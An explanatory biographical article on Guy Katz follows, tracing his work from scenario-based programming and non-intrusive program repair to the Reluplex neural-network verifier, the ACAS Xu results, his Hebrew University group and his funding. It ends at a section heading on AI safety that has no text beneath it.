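# Guy Katz: from scenario-based programming to the verification of neural networks

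## Who is Guy Katz, and what did he study for his doctorate?

Guy Katz is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as its designers intended. Much of his recent work concerns neural networks. He received his BSc from the Open University of Israel in 2007, then an MSc (2012) and a PhD (2015) from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, where David Harel supervised him. He was a postdoctoral researcher with Clark Barrett at Stanford University in 2016 and 2017, and joined the Hebrew University in 2018. These dates come from his profile at the Young Academy of Europe, an association of researchers. Katz's biography on the site of the verification conference VMCAI 2026 also dates the PhD to 2015, but Harel (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates it to 2016.

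### Some terms

Testing runs a program on a selection of inputs. Formal verification either proves that a system satisfies a stated property in every case or finds a case where it does not. A property is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "the machine never makes coffee before someone inserts a coin". A counterexample is an input or run on which the property fails, such as a run in which a customer switches the machine on, presses the button and gets coffee without inserting a coin.

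An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. For example, it would determine that x > 3, y > 2 and x + y = 5 cannot all hold. To check whether a system has a property, an engineer writes constraints that describe the system, adds a constraint saying that the property fails, and runs the solver. If the constraints cannot all hold, the system as described has the property. If they can, the solver finds a solution, which is a counterexample.

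A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units whose weights are set by training rather than by a programmer. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Katz's doctoral papers are about software that people write, but much of his work from 2017 on involves neural networks and ReLUs, though he also kept publishing on scenario-based programming.

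### Software as a set of scenarios

The software in those papers followed an unusual style, scenario-based programming, which Harel's group also calls behavioral programming. The developer writes a program as separate scenarios, each of which typically covers one requirement. In a program that plays tic-tac-toe, one scenario forbids X to move when it is O's turn, another forbids marking a square twice, and a third waits until X has two marks in a line and then requests the move that stops it. None of them refers to the others. They interact only through events, and Berzack and Katz (2025), in *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, describe the cycle that coordinates them:

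1. Each scenario runs until it reaches a synchronization point. There it pauses and declares which events it requests, which it merely waits for, and which it blocks.
2. Once all the scenarios have paused, the engine picks one event that at least one scenario requests and no scenario blocks.
3. The scenarios that requested or waited for this event advance to their next synchronization point. The others stay where they are, and the cycle starts again.

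Let Rᵢ(sᵢ) be the set of events that scenario i requests in its current state sᵢ, and Bᵢ(sᵢ) the set that it blocks. An event e can happen exactly when it belongs to some Rᵢ(sᵢ) and to none of the Bᵢ(sᵢ). If several events qualify, the engine needs a rule for choosing one, such as a fixed order of priority. If none qualifies, the program is in deadlock.

Harel's group often explains the style with a water tank. A first scenario waits for the event WaterLevelLow and then requests AddHot three times. Three portions are too little water, so the developer adds a second scenario, which waits for the same event and requests AddCold three times. If the first has priority, the tank receives three portions of hot water followed by three of cold. To meet a new requirement that the temperature stay stable, the developer leaves both scenarios unchanged and adds a third, which waits for AddHot while blocking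 AddCold, then waits for AddCold while blocking AddHot, repeating this forever.

When the water runs low, one scenario requests AddHot and another requests AddCold, but the third blocks AddCold, so the engine can only pick AddHot. The hot-water scenario then advances to its second request, and the third now blocks AddHot instead. The cold-water scenario still requests AddCold, which is no longer blocked, so the engine picks it next. The two events keep alternating until the hot-water and cold-water scenarios have each made their three requests, without any change to the older code.

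Others developed scenario-based programming before Katz began working on it. Harel had already created statecharts, a diagram language for systems that react to events, when he and Werner Damm published a second such language, live sequence charts, in 2001. In a 2003 book, Harel and Rami Marelly presented a programming method and a tool based on live sequence charts. From 2010 Harel, Assaf Marron and Gera Weiss extended the idea from diagrams to ordinary programming languages, beginning with Java, and in 2011 they and Robby Lampert presented a program for checking the resulting programs. Katz's first joint paper in the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Publications*, a list of Harel's work, dates from 2012. According to Harel, Katz's master's work was on repairing and verifying live sequence charts. His doctoral papers continue in that direction. Most provide ways to check scenario-based programs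 and to repair them when a check fails. Others deal with running the programs, for example without making every scenario pause at every step.

### Repair by adding code

Such machinery is needed because scenarios are independent of one another. That independence makes them pleasant to write, and each one may be easy to read, but the program's behavior depends on how they all combine, which they can do in many ways. Ten scenarios with ten states each can have up to ten billion joint states. Computer scientists call this growth in the number of states "state explosion", and it is the main obstacle to model checking, which verifies a program by exploring the states it can reach.

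In 2012, Harel, Katz and colleagues proposed a way to repair a faulty program without changing its existing code, in *Non-Intrusive Repair of Reactive Programs*. Their tool uses a model checker to collect all the runs that violate a required property. For each of these runs, it writes a new scenario, called a patch, that waits for the run's events in order and then blocks the last event the program controls, so that another requested event is selected instead.

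They tried the method on a tic-tac-toe program that plays O. They took a complete version and removed the scenarios that handle double attacks, in which X threatens two lines at once. The reduced program could compete with an ordinary player but lost to a skilled one. The tool then produced several patches. With rows and columns numbered from 0 to 2, one patch waits for X at (2,2), O at (1,1) and X at (0,0), then prevents O from playing at (2,0).

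X holds two opposite corners and O holds the center. If O takes the corner (2,0), X replies at (0,2), which blocks O's diagonal and threatens to win at both (0,1) and (1,2). O can block only one of them. Once a patch blocks the move to (2,0), the program makes a different move. By symmetry, the other free corner also loses, so it needs its own patch if the program ever requests it. The tool generated 26 patches in all, and a further check confirmed that the program no longer loses.

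Harel and colleagues proved that a machine-written patch can change only runs that begin with its particular sequence of events, a result they call the Locality Lemma. A hurried manual fix carries no such guarantee. Because a patch could prevent every bad move by preventing all moves, the tool treats deadlocks as violations and counts a state as bad if all its continuations are bad.

Loops require a stronger patch, because a loop can produce infinitely many bad runs. In the faulty version of the coffee machine described above, an example from the paper, a customer who asks for coffee right after power-up can get any number of free cups until somebody inserts a coin. A patch for one fixed sequence would stop only one cup. The tool instead builds a patch that tracks all the paths leading to the faulty state, including loops, and blocks the event CoffeeReady whenever the program reaches that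 state.

A patch can only remove behavior, so the program must already contain an acceptable alternative. It also cannot block events that come from the environment, such as a customer pressing a button. Finding and patching all the violations in a program without loops takes T + O(Υ·D²) time, where T is the time for an ordinary model check, Υ is the number of violating runs and D is the depth of the state graph. The method is therefore practical when a bug is rare, but slow when the program is wrong nearly everywhere.

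For large programs, Harel and colleagues suggested searching only near a failure that a user has reported. They tested this on the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which diners share forks and can all get stuck holding one each. Even this local search slowed quickly as its range grew. With nine philosophers, it took 30 seconds when limited to three events from the reported run and 45 minutes when limited to five.

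Two years later, in *Non-intrusive repair of safety and liveness violations in reactive programs*, Harel, Katz and colleagues (2014) extended the method to liveness properties. The 2012 version dealt with safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can refute them because the good thing might still happen later.

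### Abstraction and idioms

Katz took on state explosion more directly in *On module-based abstraction and repair of behavioral programs* (Katz, 2013), which he wrote alone. He used abstraction, in which the checker replaces a program's state graph with a smaller over-approximation that allows every run of the real program and usually some extra ones. If the smaller graph has no bad run, neither does the program. If it has one, the checker must determine whether the real program can produce it, and if not, it refines the abstraction by restoring some detail. Katz showed how to do this module by module for behavioral programs, and he used the repair being sought to guide which details to restore.

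In 2015 Harel, Katz, Marron and Weiss turned to the idioms themselves (requesting, waiting for and blocking events). They wrote a position paper on how the choice of idioms affects verification and, with Lampert, a more theoretical one on how compact the idioms make a program. A toy case illustrates both. Suppose event 1 may happen only at every sixth step. One scenario can count steps modulo 2 and block event 1 except at every second step, while another counts modulo 3 and blocks it except at every third. Together they need five states instead of six. If we add scenarios that count modulo 5 and modulo 7, the program needs 17 states instead of 210.

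Verification benefits too, because scenarios affect one another only through the events they declare. A checker can therefore analyze each scenario separately and combine the results without building the 210 states.

### Barrett and the SMT solver

*Theory-Aided Model Checking of Concurrent Transition Systems*, by Katz, Barrett and Harel, automated that idea and combined Katz's doctoral subject with SMT solving. They presented it in Austin in September 2015, when Katz was still at the Weizmann Institute and Barrett, a developer of the SMT solver CVC4, was at New York University. It is Katz's earliest paper with Barrett in the Weizmann Institute's list, so the two were working together by 2015, before Katz went to Stanford.

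An SMT solver such as CVC4 has a core that handles pure logic and specialist modules, called theory solvers, for arithmetic, arrays and so on. The core tentatively assumes that certain constraints hold, and a theory solver checks whether they are compatible in its own domain. If they clash, the theory solver returns the clash to the core as a new constraint, which forces the core to try something else. Other researchers had written model checkers that call an SMT solver. Katz and colleagues instead wrote a theory solver for programs made of scenarios, so that CVC4 itself explores the program's states and its arithmetic and array modules can shorten the search.

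Their introductory example is the pair of scenarios that count modulo 2 and modulo 3. The property is that event 1 never happens, and it is false. An ordinary model checker would walk through the joint states one after another. The extended CVC4 first compares each scenario with a stored collection of patterns and finds that both are simple loops, whose state depends only on the number t of steps so far. Event 1 is free of blocking only when the first scenario is in state 1 and the second in state 2. So the question becomes whether some t satisfies

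t ≡ 1 (mod 2) and t ≡ 2 (mod 3).

The arithmetic module finds a solution, t = 5. The search jumps straight to that state, skipping the four in between, and finds that event 1 can happen on the next step. If the loops had been of length 2 and 4, with the same two states to reach, t would have had to be both odd and even. The arithmetic module would have found no solution, which would have proved the property without any exploration.

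The gain is larger in another of their examples, where four tasks share one processor and recur every 5, 6, 9 and 11 time units, so the whole schedule repeats every 990 units. The property to prove is that the fourth task never runs in three consecutive slots. Arithmetic on the periods and priorities shows that a violation could occur at only 15 of the 990 moments, and the solver proves the property after examining 700 of about 55,000 states.

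Katz and colleagues compared their tool with an existing model checker for such programs on more than 120 benchmarks. On the 111 that both could solve, the new tool explored 80 percent fewer states and took 63 percent less time on average. It also solved 12 cases on which the older tool ran out of memory. It was 18 percent slower on scheduling programs that violated their property. This makes sense because the pattern for those programs is meant to show quickly that bad states are unreachable.

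The benchmarks favored the tool, though, because the authors wrote them by hand and chose scheduling programs and programs with shared arrays, the two classes for which they had stored patterns. Where no pattern fits, the tool falls back on the older model checker. A real web server was a fairer test, since its programmers had apparently not had the patterns in mind. The tool still recognized the scenarios that track open connections as cells of a shared array. It was faster on seven of ten properties, with an average speedup of 16 percent, far below the benchmark figure. Katz and Barrett soon extended an SMT solver for another particular kind of system, neural networks with ReLUs, in the 2017 algorithm Reluplex.

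## What did he and his colleagues achieve at Stanford?

Katz's best-known work from Stanford is Reluplex, an algorithm for verifying neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and their Stanford colleagues David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer used it to prove properties of networks roughly ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

Barrett and Dill specialized in verification. Barrett had moved to Stanford in 2016. According to his Stanford University profile page, *Clark Barrett*, his 2003 dissertation introduced the technique now known as SMT. Dill had shared the 2008 award of Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a leading conference in the field, for work on the theory of real-time systems. In 2021 CAV honored both men, among 21 recipients, for pioneering work on SMT. Julian and Kochenderfer had helped develop the aircraft networks that the team later verified.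 The Young Academy of Europe names only Barrett as Katz's host, so Dill was probably a collaborator rather than a second supervisor.

Katz and Barrett also worked on SMT solvers in general. *Lazy proofs for DPLL(T)-based SMT solvers*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes a way for solvers to support the answer "these constraints cannot all hold" with a proof that a separate program can check. The paper won a best paper award in 2016, according to Stanford University.

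### Why ReLUs make verification hard

Suppose an engineer wants to use a solver to prove that a network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Most of the constraints that describe the network are easy to handle because its weighted sums are linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, deals with large sets of linear equations and inequalities efficiently.

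ReLUs are the exception. A ReLU is called active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative. It is linear within each case but not across both. A solver could run the simplex method once for every combination of cases, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations. The networks the team verified had 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations per network.

No known algorithm avoids this growth on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but that nobody knows an efficient way of finding one in all cases. Checking is easy here because one can simply run the proposed input through the network. To show that finding one is hard, they built networks that encode 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, one must choose true or false for each of a set of variables so that every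 clause, such as "A or B or not C", comes out true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This gives 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. "Not C" is 1 − C. A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can equal n exactly when some choice of inputs makes every clause true. An algorithm that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

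Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Some researchers had handled larger networks by simplifying the problem. One group looked only at regions of input so small that no ReLU switches between active and inactive. Another checked a finite set of points in a region, which does not show how the network behaves between them.

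### How Reluplex works

Katz and colleagues instead extended the simplex method to handle ReLUs directly. Katz had done something similar in 2015, when he and Barrett wrote a theory solver for scenario-based programs. Lindsey Kuper of Intel Labs, who worked with the team, argued in *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) that the Stanford team succeeded because they were willing to change the inside of the solver, whereas most earlier researchers had used existing SMT solvers as black boxes.

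Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for the input and f for the output, and requires that f = max(0, b). It also keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable. Like the simplex method, it starts by setting all the variables to zero, which usually violates some bounds, and then fixes the violations one at a time. Fixing one variable may push another out of bounds, and Reluplex then fixes that one next.

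The new idea is to allow b and f to not match temporarily. Once all the bounds hold, Reluplex picks a ReLU whose two values do not match and changes one to fit the other. If this violates a bound elsewhere, Reluplex goes back to fixing bounds.

The paper includes a small example, a network with one input x, one output y and two ReLUs. The first ReLU receives x, the second receives −x, and y is the sum of what they give:

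b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂.

Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output between 0.5 and 1? It clearly can, because this network computes the absolute value of x. (Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input, which is true only when x is not negative.) Reluplex finds a solution in five steps:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
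| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y should equal f₁ + f₂ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ should equal max(0, b₁) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ should equal x |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ should equal −x |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

After step 2 all the linear constraints hold, so an ordinary simplex solver would stop there with a wrong answer. Reluplex detects that the first ReLU constraint is violated and repairs it in step 3. It never has to consider the active and inactive cases separately.

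Repairs alone are not enough for larger networks, and one technique that helps is bound tightening. Suppose the input to a ReLU is 2a − c + 1, where a lies between 0 and 1 and c lies between −1 and 0. The smallest possible input is 2·0 − 0 + 1 = 1, so the ReLU is active in every possible solution. Reluplex can then replace it with the linear equation f = b, where f is the ReLU's output and b is its input. The new bounds may also determine whether other ReLUs are active or inactive.

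Some ReLUs keep breaking however often the algorithm repairs them. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU, and in the experiments it made a case split after five, a threshold the team chose by trial. In a case split, it solves the problem once with b ≥ 0 and once with b ≤ 0. Each case adds a bound, from which Reluplex can derive more. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest.

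If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current case is impossible and Reluplex abandons it. Sometimes it can undo several splits at once. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but results from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth without exploring their other halves.

The search always ends, because Reluplex allows each ReLU only a limited number of repairs before splitting on it. Katz and his colleagues also proved that the method gives correct answers, but their program used fast approximate arithmetic, so rounding errors could still make a result wrong. In the worst case Reluplex has to make all 2ⁿ splits, like the naive method, so its usefulness depends on how it performs on real networks.

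### The collision-avoidance networks

The team tried it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing. Once a second, the system takes in sensor measurements and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3.

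According to Kuper, the developers had computed the right advice for about 120 million situations and stored it in a table. Even a reduced version of the table took up 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for aircraft hardware. In 2016 Julian, Kochenderfer and three others trained a neural network to imitate the table. A later version used 45 small networks and needed less than 3 megabytes.

However, a network only approximates the table, so someone has to check that the approximation is safe. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, Katz (2018) pointed out to a summer school that tests and simulations cover only a finite set of inputs. The inputs to these networks vary continuously, so tests cannot cover them all.

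There are 45 networks because each covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine options). Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest one. The networks were early prototypes, each with six hidden layers and a total of 300 ReLUs.

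Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about whether a certain output could reach a certain value, using two of the networks and a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi, an optimization solver, solved three, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on its three, at about a second each, but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. All eight queries had solutions, so the test measured how fast the solvers find a solution, which is usually easier than proving that none exists.

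The main experiment did require such proofs. The team wrote ten properties and looked for inputs that would violate them. These four gave the most mixed results:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | Proved on 41 (110 hours in total), timed out on 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1 (8 minutes), failed on 35 (23 hours in total) |
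| 7. If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed (11 hours) |

For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already pointed to this discrepancy, and the team said retraining would deal with it.

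Property 2 failed for almost all of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable, in effect faulting the property rather than the networks. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, which was a turn for all 36.

Reluplex proved each of the other six properties on every network it applied to. One of them is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft. Proving this on 42 networks took 7.8 hours and 52,080 case splits, or about 1,240 splits per network, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

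Each proof covers only the exact range of inputs that the team specified, which can be much narrower than the summary in words suggests. For example, the property that a network advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left applies only to distances of 250 to 400 feet and to intruders whose heading is within 0.005 radians (about 0.3 degrees) of exactly opposite. The ten properties together also do not imply that aircraft following the advice will avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues suggested proving that by combining Reluplex with other researchers' work on the table-based system.

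They also tested local robustness, which means that changing a particular input by less than a given amount never changes the network's answer. For one input, Reluplex took 11 minutes to prove that changing each of the five numbers by up to 0.025 never changes the advisory. With changes of up to 0.05, it found a counterexample in 19 minutes. Fast methods for finding such counterexamples already existed, as Kuper pointed out, so the advance was in proving that there are none. Kuper repeated some of these experiments and got similar results. A stronger property, global robustness, covers all inputs at once. Proving it requires two copies of the network, and so twice as many ReLUs, and the team could do it only for small networks.

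### What Katz told the Weizmann Institute

Katz described the results to a wider audience in the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Human Test for Computer-Written Code* (July 2017). The article compares a network to 300 switches and says the team cut the number of configurations to test from 2³⁰⁰ to around a million. That roughly matches the paper, where property 1 took 1.5 million case splits and the other properties with a result took between 24,000 and 550,000. But a single contradiction can rule out an enormous number of configurations, so Reluplex does not test a million of them one by one.

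Katz also said there that "all properties being tested held, except for one, which was later fixed". The exception is presumably property 8. But the paper's 171 checks, each of one property on one network, produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. Katz's summary leaves out the 35 networks on which property 2 failed, perhaps because the team had judged those failures acceptable. It also leaves out the timeouts, in which the solver ran out of time before establishing whether the property held. Unless the team had finished those runs by then, "held" was too strong for property 7 and for property 1 on four of the networks.

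He was more cautious about how far the method could be automated. The team worked closely with the engineers who build each system, he said, to understand which properties to check and how to speed up the checking, and "that part still requires human input". Kuper also called choosing the properties a challenge in itself. Property 2 illustrates the difficulty, since the people who wrote it changed their minds about it only after seeing the counterexamples.

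Katz added that he and the Stanford team were working with Intel on an autonomous car project, which was several scales larger than the aircraft networks and would need much more pruning. According to the SoS-VO talk abstract *Towards Formally Verified Deep Neural Networks*, Intel Labs had begun sponsoring and taking part in the research some months earlier, and the FAA also supported it. The prototype was still some way from handling the car project. It accepted only ReLU networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, while networks that process camera images generally have a different, convolutional structure. In February 2018 Kuper presented a paper on scaling the approach, written with Katz, Barrett, Julian, Kochenderfer and Intel's Justin Gottschlich, according to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks at SysML 2018* (2018).

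### The CAV Award

The *Reluplex* paper has been influential. The Hebrew University's entry for it lists 1,327 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Researchers are still building on the algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for instance, is a framework for verifying convolutional networks.

In 2024 Katz and his co-authors Barrett, Dill, Julian and Kochenderfer received the CAV Award, which is given for fundamental contributions to computer-aided verification that are at least five years old. It comes with $10,000, which the recipients share equally. The citation credits them with developing Reluplex, which "successfully applied computer-aided verification techniques to real-world deep neural networks".

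## What is his post at the Hebrew University, and who works with him and funds the work?

Katz is a professor at the Hebrew University's Rachel and Selim Benin School of Computer Science and Engineering, which he joined in 2018. He was still an assistant professor in June 2020, according to the biography for his talk *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020). The title "Prof" appears next to his name in the August 2022 syllabus for the university's *Formal Verification of Deep Learning Seminar*, a course in which master's students present papers from the field. Someone may have added the title later, but he had it by September 2023, when the university announced his European grant.

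Israeli academics normally go by "Dr." up to the rank of senior lecturer and by "Prof." from associate professor upward. Katz was therefore probably promoted to associate professor between June 2020 and August 2022, and no later than September 2023. He called himself simply "a professor" on his website in February 2026, which could mean either rank, so he may have become a full professor by then.

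### The students

Guy Amir did his doctorate with Katz from 2021 to 2024, then became a postdoctoral researcher with Nate Foster at Cornell University. He has held Rothschild and Fulbright fellowships. His early work with Katz was on binarized networks, whose weights take only two values. He then worked on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to control something, and on how well networks perform on inputs unlike their training data.

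Omri Isac earned his earlier degrees at the Hebrew University and stayed for a doctorate with Katz. He works on proof certificates for Marabou, the verification tool that succeeded Reluplex. Like the proofs that Katz and Barrett worked on for SMT solvers in 2016, these certificates let a separate program check the verifier's answer. Isac often works with Idan Refaeli, also at the Hebrew University. The two have a talk on making such proofs smaller in the VMCAI 2026 program, with Katz, Barrett and Haoze Wu of Stanford.

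Shahaf Bassan began working with Katz in January 2023, after a master's degree with two other supervisors. He studies how to explain why a network gives a particular answer. On his website, he complains that even some of the strongest explanation methods rely on "hand-waving" arguments, and he wants explanations with mathematical guarantees. His CV of February 2026 lists 14 papers with Katz, four of them at the ICLR 2026 conference. Most of Katz's papers at machine-learning conferences come from this collaboration. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists 12 by Katz, most of them co-written with Bassan.

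Yizhak Elboher works on abstraction, which replaces a network with a smaller one that is easier to verify. He had begun this work with Katz and Intel's Justin Gottschlich by 2020, and has since worked with Isac and Bassan to apply it to proof certificates and explanations.

Natan Levy measures how reliable a network is instead of proving it correct. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) estimated how likely small changes to an input are to make a network give a wrong answer. Levy has also worked on aviation. In *DEM* (2024), he, Katz, Refaeli and Raz Yerushalmi pointed out that aviation's rules for certifying commercial software do not cover neural networks.

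The group also takes master's students. One of them, Varda Zilberman, had spent a year at a small company that did mapping for the Tel Aviv light rail. According to the Hebrew University's *Machine Learning and Verification*, she returned to the university for a master's degree and, in Katz's laboratory, looked for ways to speed up verification.

### Collaborators elsewhere

Katz still works with both of his former supervisors. Barrett's group at Stanford has long experience building SMT solvers, and it develops most of Marabou with Katz's group. Wu, from Stanford, is the first of 17 authors on the 2024 paper about Marabou's second version. Amir, Isac, Refaeli and Bassan are among the others.

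Katz continues to work on scenario-based programming with Harel and Assaf Marron of the Weizmann Institute, now often combining it with machine learning. In several papers, they used scenarios to build an expert's knowledge into the training of a network. Yerushalmi, who has been affiliated with both the Hebrew University and the Weizmann Institute, was the first author of some of these papers.

A third group, led by Alessandro Farinelli at the University of Verona, joined them for a 2023 study of robot navigation. Yerushalmi, Amir, Harel and Katz wrote it with Farinelli, Davide Corsi and Luca Marzari. Farinelli's group trains robots by reinforcement learning, so it can supply networks to verify and knows which mistakes matter in a robot. Corsi has continued to write papers with Amir and Katz, including one in 2024 on using verification to decide when a safety mechanism should override a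 trained controller.

Michael Schapira, a specialist in computer networks at the Hebrew University, brought in another application from his field, where researchers have trained neural networks to manage internet traffic, for example by choosing how fast a computer should send data. Schapira, Amir and Katz published three conference papers together between 2021 and 2023, two of them with other co-authors.

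The connection with Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich is more recent. Althoff works on reachability analysis, which computes bounds that contain everything a system could do from a given range of starting points. Abstraction requires a similar computation. Althoff's colleague Tobias Ladner shared first authorship with Bassan and Elboher on a 2025 paper about computing explanations by abstraction, and the three collaborated again on a paper for ICLR 2026.

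Ekaterina Komendantskaya, a specialist in programming languages, has worked with Katz on how to decide what to prove about a network, a problem he had already met with the aircraft networks. Imperial College London's *neural network verification in search of the missing spec* describes a British project on this question with Katz as a co-investigator. Networks mostly do perception tasks, such as processing images or speech, for which nobody can fully define the right answer. Without a clear specification, it is hard to guarantee that a network has no bugs. A project that Komendantskaya led at Heriot-Watt University produced a 2022 paper with Katz, Amir and Refaeli on robustness, one candidate property, and according to Imperial College London even that involved difficult choices.

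Komendantskaya also helps with the certificates. Because a program that checks proofs may itself contain bugs, she, Isac, Katz and others wrote a checker in Imandra, a system for proving that programs are correct.

### The European Research Council grant

In 2023, the European Research Council awarded Katz a Starting Grant, which supports early-career researchers, for the project "Verifiably Safe and Correct Deep Neural Networks" (VeriDeL). CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes the project in *Optimising the transparency and precision of deep neural networks’ decision-making*. Katz acknowledges there that verification "currently only scales to medium-sized DNNs" (deep neural networks), whereas real systems are much larger, and that it is unclear how to apply the technology in practice. He warns that aircraft networks could give incorrect turning advice, apparently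 referring to the kind of network he and his colleagues had verified at Stanford.

The project has three aims:

1. To prune the search by ruling out many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs at once, as bound tightening does in Reluplex.
2. To reach still larger networks with new methods of abstraction and refinement, which Katz had used on scenario-based programs in 2013.
3. To find new kinds of properties worth proving and new areas in which to prove them, and to verify real networks there.

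Katz promises a framework for networks "orders of magnitude larger than is possible today", which literally means at least a hundred times larger. But the description gives no figure for "medium-sized" or for what was possible at the time, so it will be hard to judge whether he has kept the promise.

The exact size of the grant is also uncertain. Hebrew University (2023) announced that ten of its researchers had won Starting Grants of 1.5 to 2.5 million euros each, for a total of 16,770,424 euros. That is an average of about 1.68 million, and at least seven of the ten must have received less than 2 million. Starting Grants last up to five years. VeriDeL was probably under way by 2024, because the earliest papers in CORDIS's list of the project's publications, *Verifiably Safe and Correct Deep Neural Networks*, date from that year.

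That list contains 14 papers from 2024 and 2025. Two are about scenario-based programming, and five, the most on any subject, are about explaining the decisions of networks and other models. Explanation is not one of the three aims, but it arguably belongs under the third, since one can try to prove that certain parts of the input are enough to determine the answer. In his later progress report in CORDIS, Katz gives explanation more prominence and names robotics, aerospace and learning-based control as the areas of application.

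### Other funders

Katz also leads the Hebrew University's part in RobustifAI, a European project on generative AI that runs from June 2025 to May 2028. It has 18 partners and a total budget of 9.3 million euros, according to Hebrew University (2025). The University of Liverpool coordinates the project, and Xiaowei Huang leads the work there. The other partners include Siemens, Thales, Collins Aerospace and the German Aerospace Center.

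RobustifAI deals with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI. It focuses on settings where these models interact with people and physical machines, such as autonomous vehicles, healthcare and factories. According to CORDIS, the partners want these systems to withstand technical faults, changes in their surroundings and differences between users. One of their methods combines neural networks with symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules. This is close to Katz's recent work with Harel and Marron on using generative AI in scenario-based programming.

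The Young Academy of Europe names six more funders, without amounts or projects:

- The Israel Science Foundation is the country's main source of money for basic research.
- The US-Israel Binational Science Foundation supports joint work by American and Israeli scientists, so its money probably went to the collaboration with Barrett.
- The Israel Innovation Authority is a government agency that supports industrial research and development.
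- Airbus has an obvious interest in certifying networks for aircraft. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, studied a network that Airbus was developing, and Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus was one of the authors.
- Elbit is an Israeli defense company. Its support may be connected with a 2023 paper by Amir, Refaeli, Katz and two others on an industrial system that detects wildfires.
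- The Semiconductor Research Corporation is an American consortium that pays for university research of interest to chip makers.

By February 2026, Katz's website listed only the European Research Council, RobustifAI, the Israel Science Foundation and the Israel Innovation Authority as current supporters. The other grants had presumably ended.

### Conferences and prizes

Katz and Sebastian Junges of Radboud University chaired the program committee that selected the papers for TACAS 2026, a conference on tools for building and analyzing software and other systems. It took place in Turin in April as part of ETAPS, a joint meeting of several software conferences. Junges and Katz also edited the proceedings, *Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems* (2026). Amir, by then at Cornell, was one of two people who led the evaluation of the software and data that authors submitted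 with their papers. At the same meeting, Katz chaired a tutorial by Leonardo de Moura on Lean, a programming language and theorem prover.

Katz has also helped organize the field's smaller meetings. He, Amir, Isac and Nina Narodytska edited the proceedings of the sixth Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems, which EasyChair published.

Apart from the CAV Award, most of his recent honors are for papers written with his students. A paper on an early version of the proof checker won the best short paper award at the LOPSTR conference in 2023. According to Bassan, a paper by Bassan, Amir, Corsi, Refaeli and Katz was runner-up for best paper that year at FMCAD, a conference on formal methods in computer-aided design. The runway study won best paper of its session at an avionics conference in 2024.

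## What has his group worked out, and what does he say about AI safety?

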